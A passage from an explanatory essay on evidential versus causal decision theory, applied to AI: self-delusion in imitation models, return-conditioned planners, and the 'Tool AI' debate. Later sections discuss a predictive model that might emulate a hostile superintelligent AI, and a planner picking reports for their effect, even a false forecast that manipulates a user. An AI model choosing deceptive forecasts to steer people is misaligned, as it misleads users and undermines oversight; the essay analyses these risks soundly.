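3. Two variables in a causal graph are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or someone has conditioned on a common effect of both. (This is a consequence of the *causal Markov condition*, a basic assumption about causal graphs.)
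4. When someone makes a genuine choice, an intervention occurs.

The second and third premises imply that an intervention is normally no evidence about anything the act does not influence. The probability of the million therefore stays at p whether the agent intervenes to take one box or two. An agent who accepts all four premises will take both boxes, while one who rejects only the fourth will condition on the act itself and take one. Stern's *Decision and Intervention* quotes Glymour and Meek as saying that the camps disagree about the causal processes at work when people decide, not about "normative principles".

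The switch that earlier turned "do" into ordinary probability is an intervention in this sense. Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* defends the general thesis that probabilities after an intervention are a kind of conditional probability. Glymour and Meek add the question of which position of the switch a decision maker should take to be actual.

The fourth premise is hard to believe in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is right about 99% of people, their choices evidently depend on something the predictor can detect, and someone facing the predictor has no reason to think she is an exception. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern describes a reply that causal theorists can make. The person should doubt that she is intervening, but if she is not, she is not making a genuine choice. Since rational advice applies only to genuine choices, she should choose as if she were intervening. The reply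 is consistent, but to follow it she must act on a supposition that she believes is probably false.

She might also be unsure whether she is intervening. Stern argues that people can reasonably have intermediate confidence that they are, and that Glymour and Meek's framework does not tell them what to do. A simple approach is to average the two cases. Let t be her probability that she is intervening, and suppose that her choice is no evidence about whether she is. The probability of the million is then higher given one box than given two by 0.98 × (1 − t), so one box has the higher value unless t is above about 0.999. Even a small doubt about whether she is intervening would therefore lead her to take one box. Stern holds that the most natural extension of Glymour and Meek's framework fails, and he proposes a more general rule.

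### Choosing with knowledge of the future

Under the third premise, an intervention can be evidence about things it does not influence if someone has conditioned on a common effect of both. This can happen when an agent knows part of the future. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2015) extends Glymour and Meek's account to such cases, including decisions by time travellers and people with crystal balls.

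In Stern's example, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Either smoking or a much more dangerous genetic condition could cause this. If she smokes, that may explain the low weight, so the genetic condition becomes less likely. The same is true if she conditions on an intervention to smoke, so Glymour and Meek's rule gives her a reason to smoke, even though smoking cannot change the baby's genes.

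Firms can face a mild version of this without an oracle. Suppose a board is already certain that next year's accounts will show a loss, and knows that only an expensive plan or a dying market could cause one. Adopting the plan would provide a harmless explanation for the loss, but it would not revive a dying market.

Stern proposes that agents get the causal answer in such cases by treating the known future event as if a separate intervention had caused it. This removes the arrows into low birth weight in the graph, so smoking is no longer evidence about the baby's genes, and the woman has no reason to smoke. The proposal gives the answer that causal theorists want, but it requires her to ignore part of what the oracle's news implies, and Stern accepts that this needs a justification.

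### What Schwarz objects to

In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, the philosopher Schwarz doubts that decision theory needs interventions. One difficulty is that there may be no intervention to condition on. Suppose a person's dispositions determine what she will choose, and Newcomb's predictor makes mistakes only because it cannot see those dispositions clearly. Her choice then has no separate cause that could serve as an intervention. She still has to decide, and so does a robot, although almost nobody thinks robots have a will outside ordinary causes.

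Even if a suitable cause exists, it may have nothing to do with the agent. Random electrical fluctuations in someone's muscles could make her take one box regardless of her dispositions. They would be an intervention in the technical sense, but she does not control them, and her beliefs and desires do not affect them. It would be odd for her to base her choice on what to expect if a muscle twitch made her take one box.

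Schwarz's remaining objection, which he credits to Stern, is that the causal Markov condition concerns objective chances, which an agent may not know. Stern illustrates this with two meteorologists who both treat rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai as independent. One gives each event a chance of 0.8, and the other gives each 0.4. Someone who trusts them equally starts with a probability of 0.60 for bad air in Shanghai. If it then rains in New Orleans, the first meteorologist is probably right, so the probability of bad air in Shanghai rises to 0.67, even though the two events are causally unconnected.

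The same thing can happen with a choice. Adapting Schwarz's figures, suppose a board gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On the first, boards like this one intervene to move offices with probability 0.9, and their firms prosper with probability 0.9. On the second, both probabilities are 0.1. Moving has no effect on prosperity on either hypothesis. But if the board intervenes to move, its credence in the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and its probability of prospering becomes

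0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If it intervenes to stay, the probability is 0.18. Under Glymour and Meek's rule, the board should then move for the sake of prosperity, even though it is certain that moving does not make firms prosper.

Stern avoids this by restricting what counts as a genuine choice. One condition, *chance transparency*, requires agents to be certain how likely they are to choose each option. The probability of moving would then have to be the same on both hypotheses, so moving would not be evidence for either. A stronger condition, *chance indifference*, requires every option to be equally likely. Stern argues that it also justifies his treatment of known future events. But people often favour one option before they decide. Under this condition, keen boards that move offices five times in six would not be making genuine choices, even though they are the sort of agent that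 needs advice.

Another solution is to stop the act from changing the agent's credence in the hypotheses. With K for a causal hypothesis, Stern earlier proposed the formula

Σ_K P(K) Σ_o P(o | do(a), K) u(o),

where o is the outcome. Schwarz accepts the weights P(K) but thinks they make the "do" unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can treat "the million is in the box" and "the box is empty" as separate hypotheses. Taking both boxes is $1,000 better on each of them, whether one conditions on an act or an intervention. This is essentially the causal decision theory that Lewis and Brian Skyrms developed around 1980, with causal models as the hypotheses.

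Schwarz's simplification works if the hypotheses are detailed enough. The hypothesis "40% of firms are in crisis, and boards in crisis usually adopt the plan" is not detailed enough, because the forecast given adoption is still 0.57 under it. The board can either split this hypothesis into "we are in crisis" and "we are not" or use the do-operator to get 0.77. Splitting is better when the board can list the hidden facts that matter. The do-operator is more convenient when the board knows how common those facts are among firms but can't tell which of them holds for its own.

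### Where causal knowledge comes in

All of these formulas require a probability for each outcome of an act in given circumstances. Shaffer (2008), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, argues that a planner cannot supply these probabilities without causal knowledge, and that evidential decision theory leaves this knowledge out. In an example he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to break a sixth, which may be bad, into the same bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The usual table for this decision lists what each act would produce if the egg were good and if it were bad. The table assumes that the cook knows how eggs behave, because logic alone does not rule out that breaking the sixth egg would turn the others to gold.

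Shaffer concludes that a rational planner, human or machine, needs probabilities for statements like "if I broke this egg into the bowl and it was bad, the omelette would be ruined". Savage avoided the problem by defining an act as a rule that assigns a consequence to each state of the world, which builds the causal knowledge into the description of the act.

An evidential theorist can answer that the term P(c | k, a) covers this. Someone who has seen many eggs broken knows what usually follows, whether or not they think of it as causation. This answer is adequate for familiar acts in familiar conditions. It is weaker for a new plan, because there are no past cases and the planner has to predict its effects from knowledge of how its parts behave. The evidential theorist may use that knowledge to set the conditional probabilities. But Vassend argues that if evidential theorists can justify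 their probabilities in any way they like, their theory is no different from the causal one. Shaffer's argument is therefore strongest against an evidential theory that claims not to need causal knowledge.

Shaffer thinks causal decision theory has problems too. It needs probabilities for statements like "if I did this, that would happen", and Lewis showed that the most natural way to define them leads to absurd conclusions. Shaffer also finds the alternatives unsatisfactory, and he suggests that people who build planning systems look outside decision theory. This seems too pessimistic for a planner that has a reliable structural causal model, since it can use the do-operator to compute the probabilities it needs.

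### Acting against an inclination

A causal forecast for firms or people in general can still leave out useful information about what the decision maker is inclined to do. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl show this in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* with a casino that has two kinds of slot machine. Gamblers tend to choose the first machine if they are sober and it isn't blinking, or if they are drunk and it is. Otherwise they choose the second. The gamblers don't know that they behave this way, but the casino does, and its machines detect who is drunk and adjust the chance of winning.

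| Gambler and lights | Usual choice | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, blinking | Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk, not blinking | Machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk, blinking | Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The four situations are equally common. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a payout of at least 30%, so inspectors pay gamblers to play a randomly chosen machine, and find that both machines pay exactly 30%. The evidential forecast is 0.15 for each machine and the causal forecast is 0.30, so neither forecast gives a reason to prefer one machine. Standard learning algorithms, which try both machines and stick with the one that pays best, also do no better here than tossing a coin.

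A gambler can nevertheless win 45% of the time by always playing the machine that he is not inclined to play. He doesn't need to know about the drink or the lights. Half of all gamblers are inclined towards the first machine. If x is their chance of winning on the second, then the inspectors' figure for the second machine is an average of x and the 0.15 won by gamblers who would have chosen it anyway:

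0.30 = 0.5 × x + 0.5 × 0.15,

which gives x = 0.45. The same calculation works for gamblers inclined towards the second machine. It needs both the casino's ordinary results and the inspectors' experiment.

Bareinboim and colleagues' rule is to choose the act a that would have the highest expected result if it were set from outside for people who were about to do x. The rule treats the inclination to do x as evidence and a as an intervention. With more than two options, the calculation above is generally not enough, but an experimenter can interrupt people just before they act, record what they were going to do, and assign them an option at random. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that, when the causal graph is known, the best strategy that can use such information is at least as good as the best one that uses only ordinary interventions.

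This approach resembles the tickle defence in that agents take account of their own inclinations before they choose. Causal decision theorists can accept it too, because an inclination the agent has already noticed is part of the evidence that should set the weights P(k). In the office move example, a board's keenness should raise its estimate of the chance of failure but doesn't affect which option is better. In the casino, the inclination determines which machine the agent should play.

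A board would need to find an inclination that means the same thing as the inclinations in the data, which is difficult in practice. Directors could take a provisional vote before they hear any advice, and compare their firm with others that voted the same way. The comparison would become unreliable if they expected the adviser to recommend the opposite of whatever they voted for, since they might then vote tactically. Similarly, if a gambler who knows the rule walks towards one machine only because he plans to play the other, his first steps are no longer evidence of which machine the casino has set against him.

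## AI models that treat their own actions as evidence

The gambler in the casino can use his inclination as evidence because the drink and the lights that produce it also determine which machine pays. An AI model that imitates people can mistakenly treat its own choice as if an informed person had made it, when the choice came from a random draw inside a computer and so isn't evidence of anything.

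*Sequence models* assign a probability to each possible next item in a sequence, given the items so far. In language models the items are pieces of text, and other models use records of people driving cars or guiding robot arms. A developer can turn such a model into an agent by drawing an action from its predictions and carrying it out. As long as the model only predicts what people will do, every action in the sequence comes from someone who had reasons for it, so conditioning on the action is correct. Once the model acts, some of the actions are its own, but it still conditions on them as if people had chosen them, unless the developer changes the calculation. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the resulting errors *self-delusions*.

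### The demonstrator knew where the prize was

Their smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. A demonstrator who knows where the prize is always opens that box. The model learns from records of which box she opened and what she found, but the records don't include what she knew beforehand. The prize's location is a confounder here, like the crisis in the rescue example.

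Suppose the model predicts what the demonstrator will do next. It gives each box a probability of 1/2. When she opens box 1, the model infers that the prize is there and correctly predicts that she will win.

Now suppose the model has to choose a box itself. It still gives each box 1/2, so it picks at random, and the draw comes out as box 1. In the records, people opened box 1 only when the prize was in it. With θ for the location and a for the choice, conditioning gives

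P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1.

The model is now certain to win, by its own calculation, and it would have been equally certain if the draw had come out as box 2. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the location keeps its original probabilities:

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2.

More records would not help, because the records are accurate and the model has learned them perfectly. The example also doesn't depend on a perfect demonstrator. If she opened the right box 90% of the time, the two answers would be 0.9 and 0.5. The error disappears only if the model can also see the location, because its choice then provides no further evidence about the location.

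The delusion does no harm in a game with one move, since the model would have had to guess anyway, but it can do harm in a longer game. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The demonstrator pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model is given these probabilities, but not which arm is best, and has to imitate the demonstrator for twenty rounds.

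Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The demonstrator is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, so conditioning on the pull multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by six. The loss is three times as likely if arm 3 is not the best, so it divides those odds by three. Together, the pull and the loss double the odds that arm 3 is the best. If the model instead treats the pull as an intervention, the pull leaves the odds unchanged and the loss correctly divides them by three.

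Ortega and colleagues show three runs of each method. With conditioning, the agent settled on the best arm in one run, pulled mostly a wrong arm in another, and in the third pulled the same wrong arm nineteen times in twenty while winning only five times. With intervention, it was pulling mainly the best arm by the end of all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the odds explain why conditioning gets stuck.

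### The remedy and what it requires

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's own past actions as interventions and everything from outside as ordinary evidence. The model then learns from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them. To choose the next action, it can draw a guess about the hidden facts from its current probabilities and do what the demonstrator would do if the guess were true. This method is known as *Thompson sampling*, and they report that it converges to the demonstrator's behaviour under broad conditions.

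The remedy requires knowing the causal order. If someone waited for the model to choose a box and then always put the prize in it, choosing box 1 would make it the right box. The records would show the same frequencies, but the belief that was a delusion before would now be correct. A table of the demonstrator's choices and results is not enough, because the model also has to represent the hidden facts that influenced her choices.

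A developer who lacks such a causal model can try to produce the right behaviour through training. In the scheme that Ortega and colleagues propose, the model predicts what the demonstrator will do, draws its own action from that prediction, and continues from that action. The demonstrator, who knows the hidden facts, then says what she would have done at that point, and training raises the probability that the model gives her answer. The model's own actions in these sequences are unrelated to the hidden facts, so it learns not to use them as evidence.

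This works only while the demonstrator can answer. With recordings alone, the training fails once the model's action differs from hers, because the recording does not show what she would have done next. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a case in which the prize was elsewhere. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem and argued that solving it requires added assumptions about the hidden facts.

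In a conversation with a language model, the user's words are evidence about what the user knows and wants, but the model's own words are not. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined conversation in which a fast food AI says that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The user replies that it's tacos, and the AI agrees, but when the user asks again, the AI answers "cheeseburgers". A model may repeat its first answer if it treats that answer as coming from someone who had seen the menu.

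The same thing could happen when a language model drafts a rescue plan for a company. Suppose it writes, more or less at random, that the company will close its northern factory. In its training documents, boards that closed a factory usually knew that the factory was losing money. The model may therefore go on to forecast the savings that such boards could expect, although nobody has looked at this factory's accounts.

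This happens less often when the model has more other information to use. Ortega and colleagues expect little difference between conditioning and intervening when the user's words reveal a good deal about the hidden facts, and a large difference when they are vague. A company that includes its accounts in the request should therefore get a better forecast than one that gives only its name. Ortega and colleagues also warn that adding a model's output to its later training data would only confirm its delusions.

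### Planning by assuming success

Another way to get a plan from a predictive model is to assume that things went well and ask what the agent did. Suppose a safe act always yields 5, and a gamble yields 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. A thousand records, 500 of each act, would divide as follows.

| Act | Return | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 500 |
| Gamble | 10 | 50 |
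| Gamble | 0 | 450 |

A planner that conditions on a return of 10 uses only the 50 records in the second row. All of them show the gamble, so it gambles every time and earns 1 on average instead of 5.

The gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 regardless of who takes it or why, so there is no confounding, and the evidential and causal forecasts for each act agree. The error comes from conditioning on the return, which depends on both the act and luck. Among records with a return of 10, everyone who gambled was lucky, so the planner has in effect raised the probability of good luck from 0.1 to 1. Similarly, the model with the boxes raised the probability that the prize was in the box it had picked. Both calculations change the probability of something the agent cannot influence.

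Robotics and control researchers met a milder form of this problem when they tried to treat planning as inference. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) adds a yes-or-no variable at each step for whether the step was "optimal", and sets its probability to exp(r), where r is the reward. (Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, but subtracting 10 from every reward in the example achieves that without changing the comparison.) The planner then assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions were probably taken. If the result of each action is certain, the most probable sequence is the one with the highest total reward, so the method works.

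With uncertain results, the value of an action becomes

Q = r + log E[exp(V)],

where V is the value of the situation that follows and E is the average over the possible situations. The exponential gives most of the weight to the best result. The gamble in the table gets the value

log(0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9 × e⁰) = 7.7,

compared with 5 for the safe act, and the planner gambles 94% of the time. Levine calls such values optimistic and notes that they can lead an agent to take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward.

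His correction uses *variational inference*, which looks for the closest answer within a restricted family. If the family lets the agent's choices vary but keeps the chances of each result at their true values, then assuming success can no longer make luck more likely. The value of an action becomes

Q = r + E[V],

with an ordinary average. The gamble is now worth 1 and the planner takes it only 2% of the time. (The remaining 2% is there because this kind of planner deliberately keeps some randomness in its choices. It shrinks as the rewards get larger.) Fixing the chances in this way does for luck what the do-operator does for the firm's condition.

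### Models that take a target return

In the early 2020s, the uncorrected version came back in a popular method for learning from records. In systems such as the Decision Transformer, the developer trains a sequence model to predict each action from the situation and the total reward that followed. A user then sets a high target for total reward, carries out the action the model predicts, lowers the target by any reward received, and repeats.

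Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that this can fail however much data the model has. Naming a modest target is not always a solution. In one of their examples, a safe act always pays 1, and a gamble loses 2.5 on average but sometimes pays 1 as well. Of the records with a return of 1, two-thirds show the safe act and one-third show the gamble. A model that aims for exactly what the safe act pays will copy these proportions and average

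2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17.

They also proved when the method works. Suppose someone already knows what the agent did and what has happened so far. Given unlimited data, a model of this kind can reach a target reliably if and only if learning that the agent will reach it would not change the probability this person gives to what happens next. A total reward usually fails this test in an uncertain environment, because reaching it is partly evidence of luck.

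Their alternative, ESPER, groups the records so that knowing a record's group doesn't help predict how the environment will respond. It then labels each record with its group's average return and trains the model on those labels. In the example of the safe act and the gamble, the groups would be the two acts, with averages of 5 and 1. A request for 5 then produces the safe act, and no record is labeled 10.

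Paster and colleagues tested the methods on three tasks that involve chance. A score of 1 is the best that any method could average.

| Task | Conditioning on return | CQL, an established method | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a partly random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Each figure is an average over only three training runs, and the tasks were designed to expose the weakness because the usual tests hid it. In most Atari games and simulated robot tasks, actions that worked once will work again.

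ESPER corrects for luck, but it would not correct the model's error in the two-box example. Every record in that example ends in a prize, so averaging the results for each box gives both a perfect score. Removing the error requires knowing what the demonstrator knew.

Later work has not removed this limitation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that, in an uncertain environment, conditioning on a high return favours acts with a good best case over acts with a good average. It also reports that a small, simple network conditioned on returns matched the Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of simulated movement tasks. Conditioning on returns, rather than the Decision Transformer's more elaborate architecture, therefore seems to explain both the good results on predictable tasks and the bad results on uncertain ones.

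### Asking for an unlikely document

A user can also condition a language model on success through a prompt, for example by typing the heading "How we saved the company" and letting the model continue. The user wrote the heading, but the model predicts the text that usually follows such headings. Companies that failed rarely write them, so the advice will include whatever the lucky survivors did. Ortega and colleagues argue more generally that choosing a goal is itself an action, so conditioning on the goal gives the model false information about the hidden facts.

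*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) examines much more ambitious requests, such as asking a powerful predictive model for plans to reduce the danger AI poses to humanity. A more ambitious request conditions the model on a less likely document. As a document becomes less likely to come from people, the model may assign more probability to other sources, and it could then predict what a hostile superintelligent AI would write.

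Some invented figures show how quickly this can happen. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 that such an AI already exists and is the source of the text, and that the AI would write a document of the requested quality one time in ten. If human authors would produce such a document one time in 100, then the probability that the AI wrote it is about 1%. If human authors would manage it only one time in 100,000, the probability is

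(0.001 × 0.1) / (0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.00001) = 0.91.

The same calculation applies to the seemingly sound firm whose rescue plan suggested a hidden fraud. A user who asks for something slightly better than people usually write runs little risk of getting a document from the wrong author, but the risk is higher if the request is for something far better than people write.

According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, asking can still be worthwhile. If the model puts the probability that a hostile superintelligent AI already exists well below 50%, conditioning on a good event can do much better than simply hoping it will occur. The paper's argument concerns an idealised predictor that weighs every explanation of a text, so it is weak evidence of how strongly any existing model reacts to an ambitious heading. But it suggests asking for several modest documents instead of one extraordinary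 one.

### Repeating what has worked

A system can answer the evidential question without imitating anyone. In *Doing what has worked well in the past*, Oesterheld (2018) considers an agent that faces a series of problems like Newcomb's and does whatever has earned high rewards in similar problems before. He shows that this agent ends up following evidential decision theory. The average reward that followed an act in the past is an estimate of the expected reward given that act, which is the quantity evidential decision theory uses to rank acts. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would take one box because doing so has usually been followed by a million dollars.

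The result depends on what the agent keeps scores for, as Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), make clear. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how likely the agent is to take one box but can't foresee the individual choice. Let p be that likelihood. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box always adds 5, so one box earns 10p on average and both boxes earn 10p + 5. The agent's average over all its choices is

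p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

An agent that tries different values of p and scores each one will find that p = 1 is best and earns 10. Most standard learning systems instead score each act. Whatever the system's current value of p, taking both boxes pays 5 more, so the system drifts towards always taking both and ends up earning 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that if an agent of this second kind settles on a policy, every act the policy might choose must be at least as good as any other for an agent with that policy. This is a version of the ratifiability requirement that some evidential theorists adopted. The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every act and that its scores become accurate. Some agents never settle, for example in Death in Damascus, a problem where a person must choose between two cities and Death goes to the one where he expects to find them. The only ratifiable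 policy is to choose each city with equal probability, which an agent that nearly always takes its highest-scoring act cannot do.

Bell and colleagues think this problem can also arise with self-driving cars. Suppose a car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers cannot tell which it has chosen. Careful driving will probably look better in the records. But once a company makes all its cars careful, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them, so journeys take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The records showed the effect of careful driving when other drivers could not expect it, but the company's plan lets them expect it.

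Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that when an agent's reward comes from a person's approval, two decision theories guide the agent: its own and the one that person uses to score its actions. In the example of the firm that could save $1 million by moving offices, an overseer who scores advice using evidential forecasts from the table of firms will give "stay" the higher score. Even a system that reasons correctly about what causes high scores will then recommend staying.

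### Learning from one's own actions

Systems that keep a score for each act reach the causal answer in Newcomb's problem because, once the agent's policy is given, the individual act provides no further information about what is in the box. In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) use similar reasoning to defend ordinary conditional probabilities in general. They argue that an agent that learns by acting has access to everything that influenced its actions, so no hidden factor can have influenced both the action and the reward. Conditioning on an action therefore gives the same forecast as causing it.

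They illustrate this with an athlete deciding whether to shoot at goal. Suppose he is injured in half of his matches. When healthy, he shoots at 80% of his chances and scores with 30% of his shots. When injured, he shoots at 20% of his chances and scores with 10% of his shots. A coach who doesn't know about the injuries sees 26% of his shots go in, but if she ordered him to shoot at every chance, only 20% would. The athlete knows whether he is injured, so he forecasts 30% when healthy and 10% when injured. His forecast is the same whether he decides to shoot or the coach tells him to.

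Schulte and Poupart's condition is that the agent that produced the data and the agent that learns from it base their actions on the same observations. Data from another agent can meet this condition. The first phase of training AlphaGo used games between Go masters, and both players can see the whole board. The condition fails when the other agent acted on something the learner can't observe. For example, a driver may brake because of the tail light of the car in front. If the recording contains only positions and speeds, a system trained on it has the coach's problem.

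Even an agent that learns entirely from its own actions can't answer some questions with conditional probabilities alone. For example, an athlete who misses a shot may ask whether he would have scored by passing instead. The miss is evidence about the conditions at that moment, but he needs a causal model to infer from it what would have happened if he had passed.

The weak point in this defence is the premise that an agent is transparent to itself, which is similar to the tickle defence's premise that boards know how keen they are. The premise is easy to accept for a program that stores its inputs and draws random numbers, but harder for a system trained first on other people's text and later on its own successes and failures. The later training can correct mistakes about actions the system tries often. Its forecast for an action it has hardly tried, such as proposing a new kind of rescue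 plan, still rests mainly on what happened to people who knew things it does not.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Another reason for optimism is that an agent that confuses the two forecasts cannot do well across a wide enough range of conditions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a theorem to this effect for an agent that knows how its environment has changed and has to choose well without practising in the new conditions. The agent's *regret* is how far its expected result falls short of the best possible. If its regret is zero under every change in a certain large class, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the whole causal graph and all the probabilities that bear on its results. If its regret is small, the reconstructed model is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and may miss weak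 causal links.

The proof gradually changes the environment and records where the agent changes its decision. Suppose a regulator has made all firms adopt the rescue plan, a disaster independently ruins a known fraction q of them, and an agent bets on whether a given firm will survive. The chance of survival under the plan, without the disaster, is 0.77, so the agent should bet on survival while (1 − q) × 0.77 is above 0.5, or until q reaches about 0.35. An observer who sees the agent switch there can calculate that its causal forecast is 0.5/0.65, or about 0.77. An agent that used the evidential forecast of 0.57 would switch at about 0.12 and bet wrongly whenever q was between 0.12 and 0.35.

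Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who assesses patients' risks and moves to a ward where everyone has already received some treatment. To assess them well from the first day, she must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. Any medical AI that could do the same would have to contain equivalent knowledge. The theorem does not establish what form that knowledge takes, and it might exist only in the pattern of the system's answers.

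The theorem shows that a system has causal knowledge if it performs well under such changes, so it gives no assurance about a system whose performance under them nobody has checked. The class of changes is also very demanding, since it includes interventions on every relevant variable in the environment and random mixtures of those interventions. Richens and Everitt say that training for high rewards does not guarantee a causal model, because the training data may not determine one. The proof also covers only decisions that do not influence the environment, such as diagnoses and bets, which excludes adopting a plan. They expect the result to extend to decisions that do have effects, but the 2024 paper does not prove it.

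### Testing language models

Several recent benchmarks measure abilities that a language model would need to distinguish the two forecasts. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models know how common things are. It draws questions from large datasets about the US population and compares the models' answers with the data. This knowledge is evidential, and the paper presents it as a step towards answering causal questions. To calculate the 0.77, a model would need to know how many firms are in crisis, even if it knew exactly why firms fail.

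*InterveneBench* (2026) tests how well models design causal studies, using 744 social science studies of real policies in fields such as health, education and the environment. The model receives a description of a policy and its setting, and must reason about the policy's effect and propose a study to measure it. Each original study used one of five methods for estimating effects without a randomised trial, and a proposal gets partial credit if it matches the original design in some respects. A high score would show that a model can plan a causal study when asked for one, but not that it would recognise a board's question about a rescue plan as causal. *ACED-Bench* (2026) covers how agents built on language models acquire causal evidence and act on it.

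*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) offers some experimental support for the view that acting helps. GPT-4o, now an old model, had to work out the hidden rules of small programs, formal languages and mathematical equations. It did significantly better when it could choose its own inputs and see the results than when it only received examples. A statistical algorithm given the same data did not consistently benefit, so the data were not always more informative in themselves. The advantage seems to come partly from the model testing its own current guess. But the task was to discover a rule, so the experiment does not show whether the model would mistake its choice of input for evidence.

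A more direct test could use the table of a thousand firms without the columns of rates. The examiner would first ask how likely a firm is to survive given that its board has adopted the plan, and then how likely it is to survive if a regulator picks it at random and makes it adopt the plan. The right answers are 0.57 and 0.77. The questions should avoid the word "cause" and the do-operator, because a model may recognise a textbook exercise and still confuse the two questions when a client asks for advice. To test for self-delusion, the examiner could show the model the demonstrator's record with the two boxes, have it choose a box, and ask how likely it is to win.

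## AI planners whose forecasts influence adoption

When an AI system gives a board a plan and a forecast of its results, the forecast may determine whether the board adopts the plan. The system is then predicting a future that depends partly on what it reports, and it could give at least four forecasts.

Suppose boards can learn of the rescue plan only from the system's report, so no firm adopts the plan without the report. If the system issues the report, boards adopt the plan at the same rates as earlier, 0.8 for firms in crisis and 0.1 for other firms, and the survival rates are also as before.

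| What the forecast assumes | Expression | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| The system issues no plan | P(survival \| do(no report)) | 0.66 |
| The system issues the plan | P(survival \| do(report)) | 0.73 |
| The system issues the plan and the firm adopts it | P(survival \| do(report), adopted) | 0.57 |
| The system issues the plan and someone makes the firm adopt it | P(survival \| do(report), do(adopted)) | 0.77 |

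The survival rate of 0.73 covers all firms that receive the report, including the 62% that ignore it. A regulator deciding whether to let the system publish should compare it with 0.66, the rate without the report. A creditor who hears that a firm has adopted the plan should expect a survival probability of 0.57. A board that knows nothing about its own firm's condition should compare 0.77, the survival rate for firms made to adopt the plan, with 0.66, which is also the rate for firms made to do without it. Printing 0.57 next to 0.66 in the report will put boards off a plan that would help them.

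### A tool that only reports

The question of which forecast a planner should give came up when Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed by email whether a very capable AI could be as harmless as a program that plans car journeys. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a program that considers every possible action. For each one, a prediction function computes the outcome from a fixed set of data, and a utility function scores that outcome. The program then reports the action with the highest score. Karnofsky asked which part worried Jaan Tallinn, a programmer concerned about AI risk, and Tallinn chose the prediction function. He mostly went on to ask how powerful this function would have to be and how easily someone could connect it to a program that acts.

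Karnofsky made the argument publicly in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group working on AI risk. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part. A "tool" calculates which action would maximise some quantity and explains the calculation to the user. An "agent" does the same calculation and carries out the action. The tool is not instructed to make the quantity high, so there is no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. Google Maps, for example, has no goal that a misleading route would serve, and a user who dislikes the route can change the settings and ask again.

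A commenter on that post noticed that the prediction function was ambiguous. It could predict what happens if people carry out the action (the forecast of 0.77 in the table above) or what happens if this computation outputs the action (0.73). It might also take account of what one could infer about the world from people eventually taking the action (0.57). The commenter thought that building a tool instead of an agent would not solve this problem.

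Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He argued that "showing someone a plan" stops sounding safe when one tries to write the program. To explain a plan well, the program would have to model its user, predict how closely the user's beliefs would match the world after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system tells him he will certainly die soon, he takes his own life, and the disease is gone at no cost. A program that chose reports for their good results, regardless of accuracy, might instead give a false forecast that led the user to do something useful.

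Karnofsky has a good reply to the example, since his program scores actions, not reports. The fatal report can rank first only if the program counts what people do after reading it. But this reply covers only the choice of plan. Someone still has to write the part of the program that explains the plan, and Yudkowsky's objection applies to any method that picks explanations by their effect on the reader. He also expected that users would often have to take the forecast on trust, just as the full explanation for a chess computer's move is a search through billions of positions. Yudkowsky admitted, however, that he had not got far in stating precisely what people gain from requiring a human to approve each plan.

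### Whether the score should count readers' reactions

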